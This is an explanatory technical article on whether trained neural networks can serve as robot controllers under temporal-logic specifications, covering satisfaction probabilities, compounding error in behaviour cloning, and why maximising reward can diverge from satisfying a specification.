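# Trained neural networks as controllers under temporal-logic specifications

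## What does it mean for a controller to satisfy a specification?

A controller is a rule that maps the observed state of a physical system to an action. A simple thermostat, for example, switches the heating on below 19 degrees and otherwise leaves it off. Engineers traditionally derived such rules from equations describing the system, but in robotics they increasingly train a neural network instead. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, credit that shift with much of what robots can now do, but warn that the networks are hard to interpret and fragile outside their training conditions.

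A specification is a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable. For a machine that acts over time, it usually concerns the order and timing of events. For example, a hospital robot should reach the ward within ten minutes, stay out of the stairwell, and keep returning to its charger. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages that computer scientists first used to check programs, can express these requirements exactly.

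Sun and Shoukry (2021) argue in *NNSynth* that a network trained by imitation or reinforcement learning "can not be used directly as a controller" because it has no guarantee of meeting its specification. Their method instead builds a verified controller from relevant actions that the network contains. Many engineers do run trained networks as controllers, so Sun and Shoukry's objection must be about what anyone is entitled to rely on. Whether it holds depends on what counts as meeting a specification and how strong a guarantee is required.

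### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the plant is in a state $x(t)$, a list of numbers such as position and speed, and the controller supplies an action $u(t)$. The next state is then

$$x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + \text{noise}.$$

The function $f$ is the engineer's model of the plant, and the noise represents whatever $f$ leaves out. This may be real randomness, like gusts of wind, or ignorance about the plant. Sun and Shoukry split the plant into a known part and an unknown error. They estimate the error from data with Gaussian process regression, a statistical technique that gives a best guess and a margin of uncertainty, and they include the margin in the model as noise.

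A controller $\pi$ closes the loop by setting $u(t) = \pi(x(t))$. Each action affects the next state, which determines the next action, so a small error at one step changes the states that follow. The sequence of states from a given start is a trajectory, and specifications apply to trajectories rather than to single actions.

A neural network is one possible choice of $\pi$. It takes the numbers describing the state as input and outputs the numbers describing the action, and its adjustable weights determine how the two are related. Imitation learning adjusts the weights until the outputs match what an expert did in recorded states. Reinforcement learning adjusts them by trial and error to raise the total of a numerical reward along the trajectory. The networks can be tiny. For the robot example below, Sun and Shoukry used 121 expert trajectories and a network with two hidden layers of ten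 neurons each.

Because of the noise, a state and an action determine only a probability distribution over next states. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and one such distribution for each state-action pair. "Markov" means that the distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Lavaei, Khaled and colleagues (2020) point out in *AMYTISS* that the equation above and the decision process describe the same system, since $f$ and the noise distribution together determine all the transition probabilities.

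Once a controller makes all the choices, only chance affects the outcome, so each starting state has its own probability distribution over trajectories. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, define the satisfaction probability as the probability that a trajectory drawn from this distribution meets the specification. The network, plant model and starting state determine this number, even if nobody has calculated it. Sun and Shoukry complain that we can't determine from training alone whether a network's satisfaction probability is, for example, 0.99 or 0.2.

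### Requirements over time

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for verifying programs. Its formulas are built from statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is in the goal region". Labeling each state with the statements true in it turns a trajectory into a sequence of labels, and a formula specifies which sequences are acceptable. Besides "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "not" ($\neg$), LTL has four temporal operators. The formula $\mathsf{X}\,a$ requires $a$ at the next step, and $a\,\mathsf{U}\,b$ ("$a$ until $b$") requires $b$ at some step and $a$ at every step before it. The formula $\mathsf{F}\,a$ requires $a$ eventually, now or later, and $\mathsf{G}\,a$ requires it always. The last two are abbreviations, $\mathsf{F}\,a$ for $\mathrm{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,a$ and $\mathsf{G}\,a$ for $\neg\mathsf{F}\,\neg a$ ("$a$ is never false").

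Three short formulas cover much of what people ask of robots:

- safety: $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{obstacle}$, never be in the obstacle;
- reaching: $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{goal}$, be in the goal at least once;
- recurrence: $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\textit{charger}$, at every moment there is still a visit to the charger to come, so the robot visits it infinitely often.

LTL's operators can be combined freely. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that must visit two offices repeatedly, stay out of the conference room whenever it is occupied, and look into the break room at least once. This task can be written in a single line of LTL but would be hard to express as a reward.

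A plain map from state to action is sometimes not enough. A robot in the corridor between the two offices must turn left or right depending on which office it visited last, but a fixed map from position to action sends it the same way every time. Yang and colleagues note that the best controller for an LTL formula depends in general on the history. The usual remedy is to store the relevant history as part of the state; for the two offices, three memory states are enough. Deadlines raise a similar problem, since a robot with one step left may need a different action from a robot in the same place with fifteen left. Sun and Shoukry therefore give the network the time step as an extra input.

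### Formulas with a horizon and formulas without

How much of a trajectory one must observe to decide whether it satisfies a formula depends on the formula. $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{goal}$ holds once the robot reaches the goal, whatever happens later, but no finite stretch of behaviour can refute it, because the robot might still arrive. A single collision permanently refutes $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{obstacle}$, but no number of collision-free steps can confirm it. For recurrence, no finite stretch of behaviour can confirm or refute the formula.

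Adding a deadline removes the difficulty, because "reach the goal within 16 steps" is decided by step 16 at the latest. Yang and colleagues call a formula finitary if it is decided on every trajectory within a fixed number of steps, the horizon $H$. These are exactly the formulas for which both success and failure can always be detected in finite time. They can be long in plain LTL (requiring $a$ for 100 steps takes a conjunction of 100 terms), so it is convenient to write $\mathsf{F}_{\leq 16}$ for "at some step from 0 to 16" and $\mathsf{G}_{\leq 16}$ for "at every step from 0 to 16".

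The word "liveness" tends to obscure the importance of the horizon in this literature. Sun and Shoukry divide their specification into "safety" and "liveness", and the liveness part requires the robot to reach the goal within $H$ steps. In the standard terminology, that deadline makes the requirement a safety property. By Alpern and Schneider's definitions, which *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) restates, a safety property is one that a finite stretch of behaviour can definitely refute, and a liveness property is one that any finite stretch can still be extended to satisfy. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) describes liveness equivalently as a property that no finite prefix refutes. A run of $H$ steps that never reaches the goal refutes the bounded requirement, but without a deadline no finite run could. *Reactive Safety* (2011) makes the same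 point with a coffee machine that must start brewing after someone presses the button. If the wait has no bound, no finite observation proves the machine broken.

Loose usage is harmless unless a reader forgets the $H$ and mistakes a result about sixteen steps for one about "eventually".

### The robot on the square

A small benchmark will serve as the running example. Lavaei and colleagues introduced it to demonstrate AMYTISS, their software for computing controllers, and Sun and Shoukry took it over as their first experiment. A robot moves on the square $[-10,10]\times[-10,10]$. It must reach the goal $[5,7]\times[5,7]$ within 16 steps and never enter the obstacle $[-2,2]\times[-2,2]$. In symbols:

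$$\varphi = \mathsf{G}_{\leq 16}\,\neg\textit{obstacle}\;\wedge\;\mathsf{F}_{\leq 16}\,\textit{goal}.$$

The action consists of two numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$, each between $-1$ and $1$. Leaving aside a bounded disturbance, which Sun and Shoukry drop, the model of Lavaei and colleagues is

$$x_1(t+1) = x_1(t) + 10\,u_1\cos(u_2) + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2(t+1) = x_2(t) + 10\,u_2\sin(u_2) + \text{noise},$$

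with Gaussian noise of variance 0.75 in each coordinate, so that a typical random shove is a little under one unit.

Two details of this model look like misprints. First, Sun and Shoukry omit the factor 10. Without it, the control lifts the robot by at most 0.84 units per step, or 13.5 units in 16 steps, but a robot on the bottom edge needs to climb 15. Second, both papers print $u_2\sin(u_2)$ in the second equation, where a vehicle with speed $u_1$ and heading $u_2$ would have $u_1\sin(u_2)$. The printed term is never negative, so control can push the robot up but only noise can bring it down. The definitions here don't depend on these details, but anyone reproducing the benchmark should check the code.

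The table shows two trajectories from the same start, without noise. The detour goes round the obstacle, and the direct route heads straight for the goal. After the last state in the table, each robot stays where it is until step 16. The two right-hand columns give the distance to the edge of the obstacle and of the goal, measured along the axis that determines whether the robot is inside or outside. The distance is negative when the robot is inside the obstacle or outside the goal.

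| Route | Step | State | Outside the obstacle by | Inside the goal by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0 | (−6, −4) | 4 | −11 |
| Detour | 1 | (−3, 0) | 1 | −8 |
| Detour | 2 | (0, 4) | 2 | −5 |
| Detour | 3 | (5.5, 6) | 4 | 0.5 |
| Direct | 0 | (−6, −4) | 4 | −11 |
| Direct | 1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | −6 |
| Direct | 2 | (6, 6) | 4 | 1 |

The detour satisfies $\varphi$ because no state lies in the obstacle and the state at step 3 lies in the goal. The direct route violates $\varphi$ because its state at step 1 lies in the obstacle, and no later state can reverse that violation, even though the route reaches the goal a step sooner and ends at the goal's exact centre.

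LTL gives only a yes or no answer. Signal temporal logic (STL), a related logic for real-valued signals and explicit time intervals, also gives a score called the robustness. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) sets out the rules for computing it. "Always" takes the minimum of the margin over time, "eventually" takes the maximum, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. For the detour, the obstacle margin is never below 1 and the goal margin reaches 0.5, so the score is $\min(1,\,0.5) = 0.5$. For the direct route, it is $\min(-1,\,1) = -1$. A positive score means the trajectory satisfies the specification, and its size measures how much disturbance the trajectory can absorb. The detour still passes if every coordinate shifts by less than 0.5, but this is a small tolerance here because one step of the noise moves a coordinate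 by more than that over half the time.

On this detour, however, the straight line from the robot's state at step 1 to its state at step 2 cuts through a corner of the obstacle. The formula is checked only at whole steps, so this crossing doesn't affect the verdict. If the robot drives along that line and one scores the continuous path instead of the samples, the robustness drops to about $-0.29$ and the verdict changes to a violation. Tumova and colleagues list both ways of recording a robot's labels, at regular intervals or whenever a label changes, and either is legitimate. But in this benchmark the robot can move up to ten units in a single step and the obstacle is four units wide, so a controller could take the robot straight through the obstacle and still satisfy $\varphi$ as the benchmark evaluates it.

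In $\varphi$, "never enter" means that the robot must avoid the obstacle for all 16 steps, even after it reaches the goal. The alternative, $\neg\textit{obstacle}\;\mathsf{U}_{\leq 16}\,\textit{goal}$, requires the robot to avoid the obstacle only until it reaches the goal. Sun and Shoukry write their specification in the first form, but their algorithm, like that of Lavaei and colleagues, counts a run as a success as soon as it enters the goal, which matches the second. A robot that reached the goal safely at step 3 and rolled into the obstacle at step 9 would violate $\varphi$ but satisfy the alternative.

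### From one trajectory to a guarantee

So far we have considered whether a single trajectory satisfies a formula. A controller produces a different trajectory for each initial state and noise sequence, and people use "satisfies the specification" to mean at least four different things.

The most demanding sense is a worst-case guarantee that every trajectory from every permitted start satisfies the formula, whatever the disturbances are. This is a reasonable requirement when the disturbances have a known limit. Tumova and colleagues, for example, describe an underwater vehicle that must meet its specification against any current up to a certain strength. No controller can provide this guarantee for the robot on the square, because Gaussian noise has no maximum and every action at every step therefore carries some chance, however small, of landing in the obstacle.

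As long as the robot stays on the square, its chance of hitting the obstacle at each step is at least some fixed positive number, so over an unlimited horizon it will hit the obstacle with probability one. Every controller therefore satisfies $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{obstacle}$ with probability zero, although the same controllers may do very well on the 16-step version.

With unbounded noise, the strongest promise on offer is a per-start guarantee. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, state theirs in this form. For a set $\mathcal{X}_0$ of initial states and a threshold $p$,

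$$\mathbb{P}_{x_0}[\text{reach the target without first entering the unsafe set}] \geq p \quad\text{for every } x_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0.$$

The guarantee has no time limit. This is possible because the until-form only requires the robot to avoid collisions until it arrives. The robot's chance of success is at least $p$ from every starting point in $\mathcal{X}_0$.

Sun and Shoukry require the satisfaction probability to be at least $p$ on average over the initial states, not for each one. In their theorem, the controlled system satisfies the specification "with probability at least p", which sounds like a guarantee for each initial state. Only their definition of that probability shows that it is an average.

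Suppose the robot can start in one of two regions of equal size. From anywhere in the western region it succeeds every time. From anywhere in the eastern region it succeeds half the time. The average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.5 = 0.75.$$

A controller with these figures meets a 75 per cent requirement on average, but if the requirement applies to each start separately, it fails at every point of the eastern region. If the owner parks the robot in the east overnight, it will fail on about half of all mornings. The average does not reveal this, because a controller that succeeds 75 per cent of the time from every start has the same average, as does one that always succeeds from three quarters of the starts and always fails from the rest. In general, a controller with an average of $p$ may be certain to fail from a fraction $1-p$ of the starting states.

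An average is the right figure if the starts are random and the average weights each start by how often it occurs in use. It can also make a controller look worse than it is. The obstacle takes up 16 of the square's 400 square units, and under $\varphi$ a robot that starts inside it has already failed, so no controller can average more than 96 per cent over the whole square.

The worst-case, per-start and averaged guarantees are mathematical statements about a model, whereas a statistical estimate comes from running the closed loop, in simulation or for real, and counting successes. If 970 of 1,000 runs satisfy the formula, the satisfaction probability is probably near 97 per cent for starts chosen in the same way, with a margin of error that depends on the number of runs. Such a claim involves two probabilities, one for the noise that affects the robot and one for the random choice of sample.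 Žikelić and colleagues describe run-time safety methods of this form, which with probability $1-\delta$ compute an action that is safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. They object that the error accumulates at each state. Even if $\delta$ is ignored, an $\varepsilon$ of one per cent guarantees only $0.99^{16}$, or about 85 per cent, over the robot's 16 steps, and about 37 per cent over 100.

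## Why is copying an expert well not enough?

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. The network learns to predict the expert's action from the recorded state, using the same kind of supervised learning as networks that label photographs. The expert may be a person with a joystick or a slow but reliable planning program. The network does not control anything until training is over.

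Two errors matter here, and it is easy to mix them up. One is the error on the expert's states, which is the average distance between the network's action $\hat\pi(x)$ and the expert's action $\pi^*(x)$ at states the expert visits. The other is the error when the network drives, so that its own actions determine which states come next. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, write the two, up to the choice of norm, as

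$$E_{\text{expert}}=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\,\|\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\|,\qquad E_{\text{drive}}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\text{cost}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\text{cost}].$$

The subscript on each expectation shows which controller produces the trajectories. Training reduces the first error, which we can estimate from held-out demonstrations. But a specification applies to the trajectories that the network itself produces. If the second error is much larger than the first, the network's mistakes have compounded.

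### How a small error grows

The first state resembles the training data, so the network's action there is nearly right. The small error puts the next state slightly off the expert's path. No demonstration passed through that state, so the training data don't determine the action there, and the network's output depends on how its weights generalize. The action may steer back towards the path or further away, and if it steers away, the following state resembles the training data even less. Supervised learning normally assumes that future inputs resemble the training inputs, but a controller breaks this assumption because its outputs determine its later inputs.

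Suppose the expert drives exactly along a path that clears an obstacle by 1 unit. The network's first action leaves it 0.001 off the path, and each further step enlarges the deviation by 20 per cent. After 40 steps the deviation is

$$0.001\times 1.2^{40}\approx 1.47,$$

and it exceeds the clearance from step 38 onwards. After 16 steps it is still only 0.018, which nobody would notice. If the network also makes a fresh error of 0.001 in the same direction at every step, the vehicle uses up its clearance by step 30. Had each step shrunk the deviation by 20 per cent instead, those fresh errors could never have added up to more than $0.001/0.2=0.005$.

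The training error is the same for both networks, although one hits the obstacle and the other stays within 0.005 of the path. It is measured only at states the expert visited, and the expert never left the path. At those states, both networks' actions are off by 0.001 at each step, or one millionth if the error is squared.

### The older bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classical analysis. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the network picks a different action from the expert's, measured on the expert's states, and let each of $H$ steps cost between 0 and 1. The total cost $J$ then satisfies

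$$J(\hat\pi)\leq J(\pi^*)+H^2\varepsilon.$$

The network can make its first mistake at any of the $H$ steps, with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each, and may then incur the full cost for up to $H$ steps. The extra cost is therefore at most $\varepsilon H^2$, which for $\varepsilon=0.001$ is about 0.26 over 16 steps and 10 over 100. In some problems, the extra cost does grow quadratically with $H$.

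For a temporal-logic formula, the same reasoning gives a milder result because a trajectory can fail only once. As long as the network has agreed with the expert at every step, its trajectory is one the expert could have produced. The probability that they ever disagree is at most $H\varepsilon$, so the network's satisfaction probability is at most $H\varepsilon$ below the expert's. For 16 steps and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the gap is at most 1.6 percentage points. Accurate cloning therefore gives a limited guarantee for a controller that chooses from a small set of actions, given a reliable estimate of $\varepsilon$ and the expert's own satisfaction probability.

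*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The engineer lets the network control the system, records the states it reaches, asks the expert for the right action in each, adds the answers to the data and retrains, repeating this for several rounds. The extra cost is then roughly $uH\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error on states the network itself visits and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant. If one slip can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is again quadratic in $H$. DAgger also requires an expert who can judge states that no expert would have entered, and somewhere safe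 to run a half-trained network.

Both analyses count exact agreement, which makes sense for "left" and "right" but not for a steering angle. A network that outputs real numbers almost never matches the expert exactly, so $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bounds are useless. One can round the actions to a grid, but this introduces an error that may compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that the damage from rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the plant is stable and the policy satisfies a smoothness condition.

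### An exponential gap

Simchowitz and colleagues study imitation with continuous actions in conditions that look favourable. The plant has no noise, and the expert's action is a deterministic, smooth function of the current state. The effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both when the plant runs by itself and when the expert controls it. The learner sees $n$ demonstrations but does not know the plant's dynamics and cannot experiment.

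They then restrict the imitator to what they call simple policies. Such a policy is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added random noise whose distribution is the same in every state. An ordinary network trained by behaviour cloning fits this description. For suitable families of problems, some learner achieves an error of order $\varepsilon_n$ on the expert's states, where $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows. Yet for every learner that returns a simple policy, at least one problem in the family gives a driving error of at least

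$$C\cdot\min\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\; c\},$$

where $C$ is a constant and the ceiling $c$ depends on how sharply the policy may bend. It makes no difference how the learner uses the demonstrations, so the result also covers offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data and rewards without further trials.

The factor $1.05^H$ is about 2 for 16 steps, 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. This factor would hardly matter for the robot on the square. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it shows that such plants exist but not that any particular robot is one of them. If the plant itself may be unstable, the factor rises to $2^H$, and no type of policy avoids it, even one with memory, as long as the state has enough dimensions.

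The proof rests on two plants that produce identical demonstrations. Their construction has an adjustable parameter, and setting it to 0.2 gives

$$\text{plant A:}\quad x_1' = 1.2x_1+0.3x_2+u_1,\quad x_2'=-0.3x_1+0.6x_2+u_2,$$
$$\text{plant B:}\quad x_1' = -0.95x_1+0.3x_2+u_1,\quad x_2'=0.6x_2+u_2,$$

where a prime marks the next state. With no control, both plants settle to zero from any start. Now let the demonstrations start on the line $x_1=0$. In either plant the expert plays $u_1=-0.3x_2$ and $u_2=0$ there, which keeps $x_1$ at exactly zero while $x_2$ dies away. The recordings are the same, so the learner cannot know which plant it has.

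Off the line the two experts behave differently. Expert A adds $-1.2x_1$ to $u_1$, and expert B adds $+0.95x_1$. The learner has to guess a coefficient $a$ for this term, since any smooth policy looks linear close to zero. A faithful copy also cancels the $0.3x_2$ term, as the demonstrations show, and this leaves

$$x_1'=(1.2+a)\,x_1\ \text{ in plant A},\qquad x_1'=(a-0.95)\,x_1\ \text{ in plant B}.$$

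In plant A a deviation shrinks only if $a$ is below $-0.2$, and in plant B only if $a$ is above $-0.05$, so no value of $a$ works for both. The best compromise, $a=-0.125$, makes deviations grow by 7.5 per cent a step in both plants. With $a=0$, deviations in plant A grow by 20 per cent a step, as in the earlier example. The initial deviation from the line comes from a second group of starting states, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate.

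Applying no control would have kept both plants safe, but it would have copied the expert poorly. In plant A, the link between the two coordinates stabilises $x_1$. The expert cancels that link and supplies its own correction, but the correction never appears in the data because $x_1$ is always zero there. The learner therefore copies the cancellation, which removes the plant's natural stability, and has to guess the correction.

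Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a four-dimensional version of plant A, with 8,192 demonstrations and runs of up to 32 steps. During training, ordinary cloning's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its driving error rose. A diffusion policy did better. This is a network that turns random noise into an action through repeated refinement, so it can represent several alternative actions for one state. It did better still with action chunking, in which the network predicts a sequence of actions and the robot executes several of them before the network receives the state again. Random actions outperformed every trained policy in the end, because the undisturbed plant is stable and random actions don't feed deviations back into it.

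### Ways round the obstacle

Knowing the dynamics removes the problem in principle. A learner with a correct model can consider only policies that keep that model stable, and its error when driving the system then stays proportional to its error on the expert's states. Simchowitz and colleagues concede that this search may be computationally inefficient. Sun and Shoukry have a model of the plant, with a margin for what they don't know, so the impossibility result can't explain why their network lacks a guarantee. Plain cloning has no guarantee even when a model is available, because it doesn't use the model.

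Better data also help. The two plants are indistinguishable only because the expert's states all lie on a line. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the demonstrations spread smoothly over the surrounding states and the expert's own loop is stable, the bound on the driving error of ordinary cloning grows only linearly with the horizon, even if the plant is unstable without control. Random gusts can supply some of that spread, although the theorem concerns plants without noise.

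An engineer can also create the spread deliberately. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding noise to the expert's actions as the robot executes them, while recording the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot off the path, so the data include the expert's recoveries. If the dynamics and policy are smooth and the expert's closed loop is stable, training on half noisy and half clean demonstrations keeps the squared driving error within a constant times $H$ times the squared training error. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, noise that shifted each motor command by about 0.4 on a scale from $-1$ to $1$ improved the clone, but clones trained on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones performed disastrously. With the intended actions recorded,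 the method roughly matched DAgger on this task, although the network never drove during data collection.

Action chunking changes the controller but not the data. While a chunk of actions runs, the network cannot react to a deviation and so cannot amplify it, and a stable plant damps the deviation in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks, paired with a suitably stable internal model, keep the driving error within a constant multiple of the training error over any horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the plant. In a simulation of the Simchowitz construction, they trained networks with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions on 100 demonstrations. All reached a training error of at most $10^{-6}$, but the driving error still grew exponentially for the network that acted one step at a time. Chunking fails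 if the plant is unstable without feedback, and it made performance much worse on HalfCheetah.

The robot on the square does not meet the stability condition either. Its position does not change when it receives no action, so a deviation does not grow or shrink on its own, but noise keeps adding to it. After four steps without an observation, each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 1.7 units, and the goal is only 2 units wide.

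Chunking works on many manipulation tasks, but researchers disagree about why. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunking with a delayed policy, which computes a new action at every step but from an observation several steps old. The table gives success rates in per cent on simulated tasks from the Libero and Robomimic benchmark suites.

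| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Delayed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 |

A delayed policy decides just as often as an ordinary one, so making fewer decisions can't explain its gains. Lazzati and colleagues argue that older observations are less corrupted because less error had built up when they were made. For smooth plants without noise, they prove that an ordinary policy's error can grow like $2^H$, whereas the bound with chunks or a delay of $k$ steps is $(k+1)^{H/k}$ if the network can predict the expert's actions that far ahead. For $H=16$ and $k=4$, these factors are 65,536 and 625. On the Robomimic tasks, chunks beat any single delay. They attribute this to an averaging effect, as if several predictors were taking turns.

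In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give compounding error a smaller role in explaining why it helps to execute actions in chunks. They trained networks to assemble a piece of furniture in simulation by copying a scripted expert that used only information the network could also see. With 100 demonstrations, chunks of four actions worked best, as the compounding account predicts. With 200 or more, acting one step at a time was best. When they gave the expert human habits, such as pauses whose length the network couldn't see, chunks regained their advantage, and three rounds of a DAgger variant did not remove it. A network that sees only two frames can't tell how long it has been pausing, so it may never start moving again. With 1,000 demonstrations and a memory of 12 to 20 frames, executing fewer actions at a time was again best, with 93.2 per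 cent success against 90.6 for the best short-memory network.

Zhang and colleagues found that chunks helped on Tool Hang even with an expert that needed no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this was because the data set was small or because the expert succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also reports that cloning error grows strongly with the horizon in simulated locomotion, and suggests that the cause may be the learner's inability to represent the expert's behaviour more than a shortage of data. Compounding error is real, but with a few hundred good demonstrations it may well not be the main reason a cloned robot fails.

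### When the copy is close

Even if the remedies work and the network's trajectories stay near the expert's, the specification has played no part in training. The cloning loss adds up differences between actions and doesn't include the obstacle, the goal or the deadline. An action error of 0.1 adds the same amount to the loss in open space as it does beside the obstacle. Two networks with equal losses can therefore have quite different probabilities of satisfying the specification, and more training doesn't systematically favor the safer one.

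The expert may itself violate the formula. A perfect copy satisfies the formula with the same probability as the expert, so if the expert succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so does the copy. Discarding the failed runs, as Zhang and colleagues did, doesn't necessarily help, because where chance decides the outcome, the successful runs contain the same risky action. An expert can also be working to a different specification. Someone who steers the robot to the goal in 20 steps, or who sees no harm in driving through the obstacle after reaching the goal, will consistently violate $\varphi$ in their demonstrations.

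Finally, a copy can stay close to the expert on average and still enter a forbidden state. The detour in the previous section has 17 states, counting the start. A copy that matches 16 of them exactly and misses the other by 1.7 units has an average deviation of 0.1 units. At step 1 the detour clears the obstacle by only 1 unit, so a miss of that size there can put the robot inside the obstacle.

The detour still satisfies $\varphi$ if its points shift by less than 0.5 in each coordinate, so a small enough bound on the network's largest deviation would guarantee that its copy also satisfies $\varphi$. Simchowitz and colleagues restate a lemma that gives such a bound for plants without noise. If the expert's loop shrinks deviations by 20 per cent a step, and the network's action is within 0.08 of the expert's at every state within 0.4 of the expert's path, then the network's trajectory stays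 within 0.4 of that path, and a copy of the detour would satisfy $\varphi$. But the condition must hold at every state that close to the path, including those that no demonstration visited, and a low average error at sampled points on the path does not establish this.

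## Why is a high reward not enough?

Unlike cloning, reinforcement learning has the network control the plant during training, so it is trained on the states that its own errors lead to, and it lets the designer write the goal and the obstacle into the reward. But training raises the expected total reward, which generally differs from the probability of satisfying the specification. Most algorithms also discount rewards, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. A policy with the highest possible reward can therefore violate the specification more often than another policy does.

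### A reward that prefers the riskier route

Suppose a robot has 50 steps to reach a goal without a collision. A short route takes 10 steps and ends in a collision 5 per cent of the time. A detour takes 40 steps and is perfectly safe. The designer sets $\gamma=0.95$, pays 1 for reaching the goal and charges a penalty $c$ for a collision, with either amount falling due at the end of the route. The two routes are then worth

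$$\text{short: }\;0.95^{10}\,(0.95-0.05c)\approx 0.599\,(0.95-0.05c),\qquad \text{detour: }\;0.95^{40}\approx 0.129.$$

With $c=1$, the short route has a value of 0.539, four times that of the detour. A perfectly trained robot therefore takes the short route and violates the specification in one run out of twenty, even though a policy that never violates it is available. The detour has the higher value only when $0.95-0.05c$ is below $0.95^{30}\approx 0.215$, which requires a penalty $c$ above about 14.7.

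A larger collision penalty $c$ can make the robot prefer the detour, but how large it must be depends on the risk. If the robot collides on the short route only 1 per cent of the time, $c$ must exceed $(0.99-0.215)/0.01$, or about 77.5. Suppose a second building has no detour, and the only route to the goal has a 5 per cent risk of collision. Any penalty above 19 gives that route a negative expected reward, so the policy with the highest reward is to stand still, which never satisfies the specification. No single penalty works in both buildings, and a designer who doesn't know the collision rates can't tell which building the robot is in.

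For a formula with a horizon, the expected reward equals the satisfaction probability if every run that satisfies the formula gets a reward of 1 at the end, every other run gets 0, and rewards are not discounted. But an untrained robot rarely succeeds, so nearly all its early runs get 0 and it learns little from them. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, such as a bonus for getting closer to the goal. If they choose the bonus carelessly, a higher expected reward may again not mean a higher satisfaction probability.

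Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that, without a horizon, no discounted reward can replace the specification "eventually reach the goal" if the designer must choose the reward without knowing the transition probabilities. This holds even for rewards that depend on the whole history.

A simplified version of their argument has two actions. The quick action reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck for good. The patient action reaches the goal with probability 0.001 and otherwise changes nothing, so a robot that keeps repeating it arrives with probability one. With a reward of 1 for arriving and $\gamma=0.95$, the quick action has a value of 0.855 and the patient one 0.019. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999 gives the patient action the higher value, 0.909 against 0.900.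 But if the patient action succeeds only once in 10,000 tries, its value drops to 0.50, and the quick action again scores higher despite being less likely to reach the goal. The same happens for any discount factor below 1 if the patient action's chance of success per try is small enough.

Averaging the reward over an unlimited run works better. If the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step after it first reaches the goal, its long-run average is 1 if it ever reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Alur and colleagues left open whether such averages could represent every LTL formula. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) showed that they can, provided the reward has a finite memory. The paper illustrates the need for memory with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward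 depends only on the current move, a car that visits once and then drives on forever has the same long-run average as a car that never visits.

### A network that sees only its position

The policy needs memory as well, like the robot that alternates between two offices, and a simple case shows how much its absence can cost. Picture a corridor with A at the left end, B at the right end and the robot's start between them. The task is to visit A first and then B:

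$$\neg B\;\mathsf{U}\;(A\wedge\mathsf{F}\,B).$$

Suppose the network is deterministic and its only input is the robot's position. If it chooses left at the start, the robot goes to A, returns to the start and goes left again, so it never reaches B. If it chooses right, the robot reaches B first. In both cases the probability of satisfying the specification is zero, regardless of the reward or the length of training.

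Random choice helps a little. The robot must go left from the start the first time and right the next, which one bit of memory would let it do every time. If the network instead goes left with probability $q$ on each pass, and there is time for only one pass after A, the robot succeeds with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 25 per cent, at $q=0.5$. With unlimited time, the robot can pass the start as often as it needs to, and the satisfaction probability rises to $q$. But at $q=0.99$ the robot then takes 100 passes on average to get from A to B, and at $q=1$ it never gets there.

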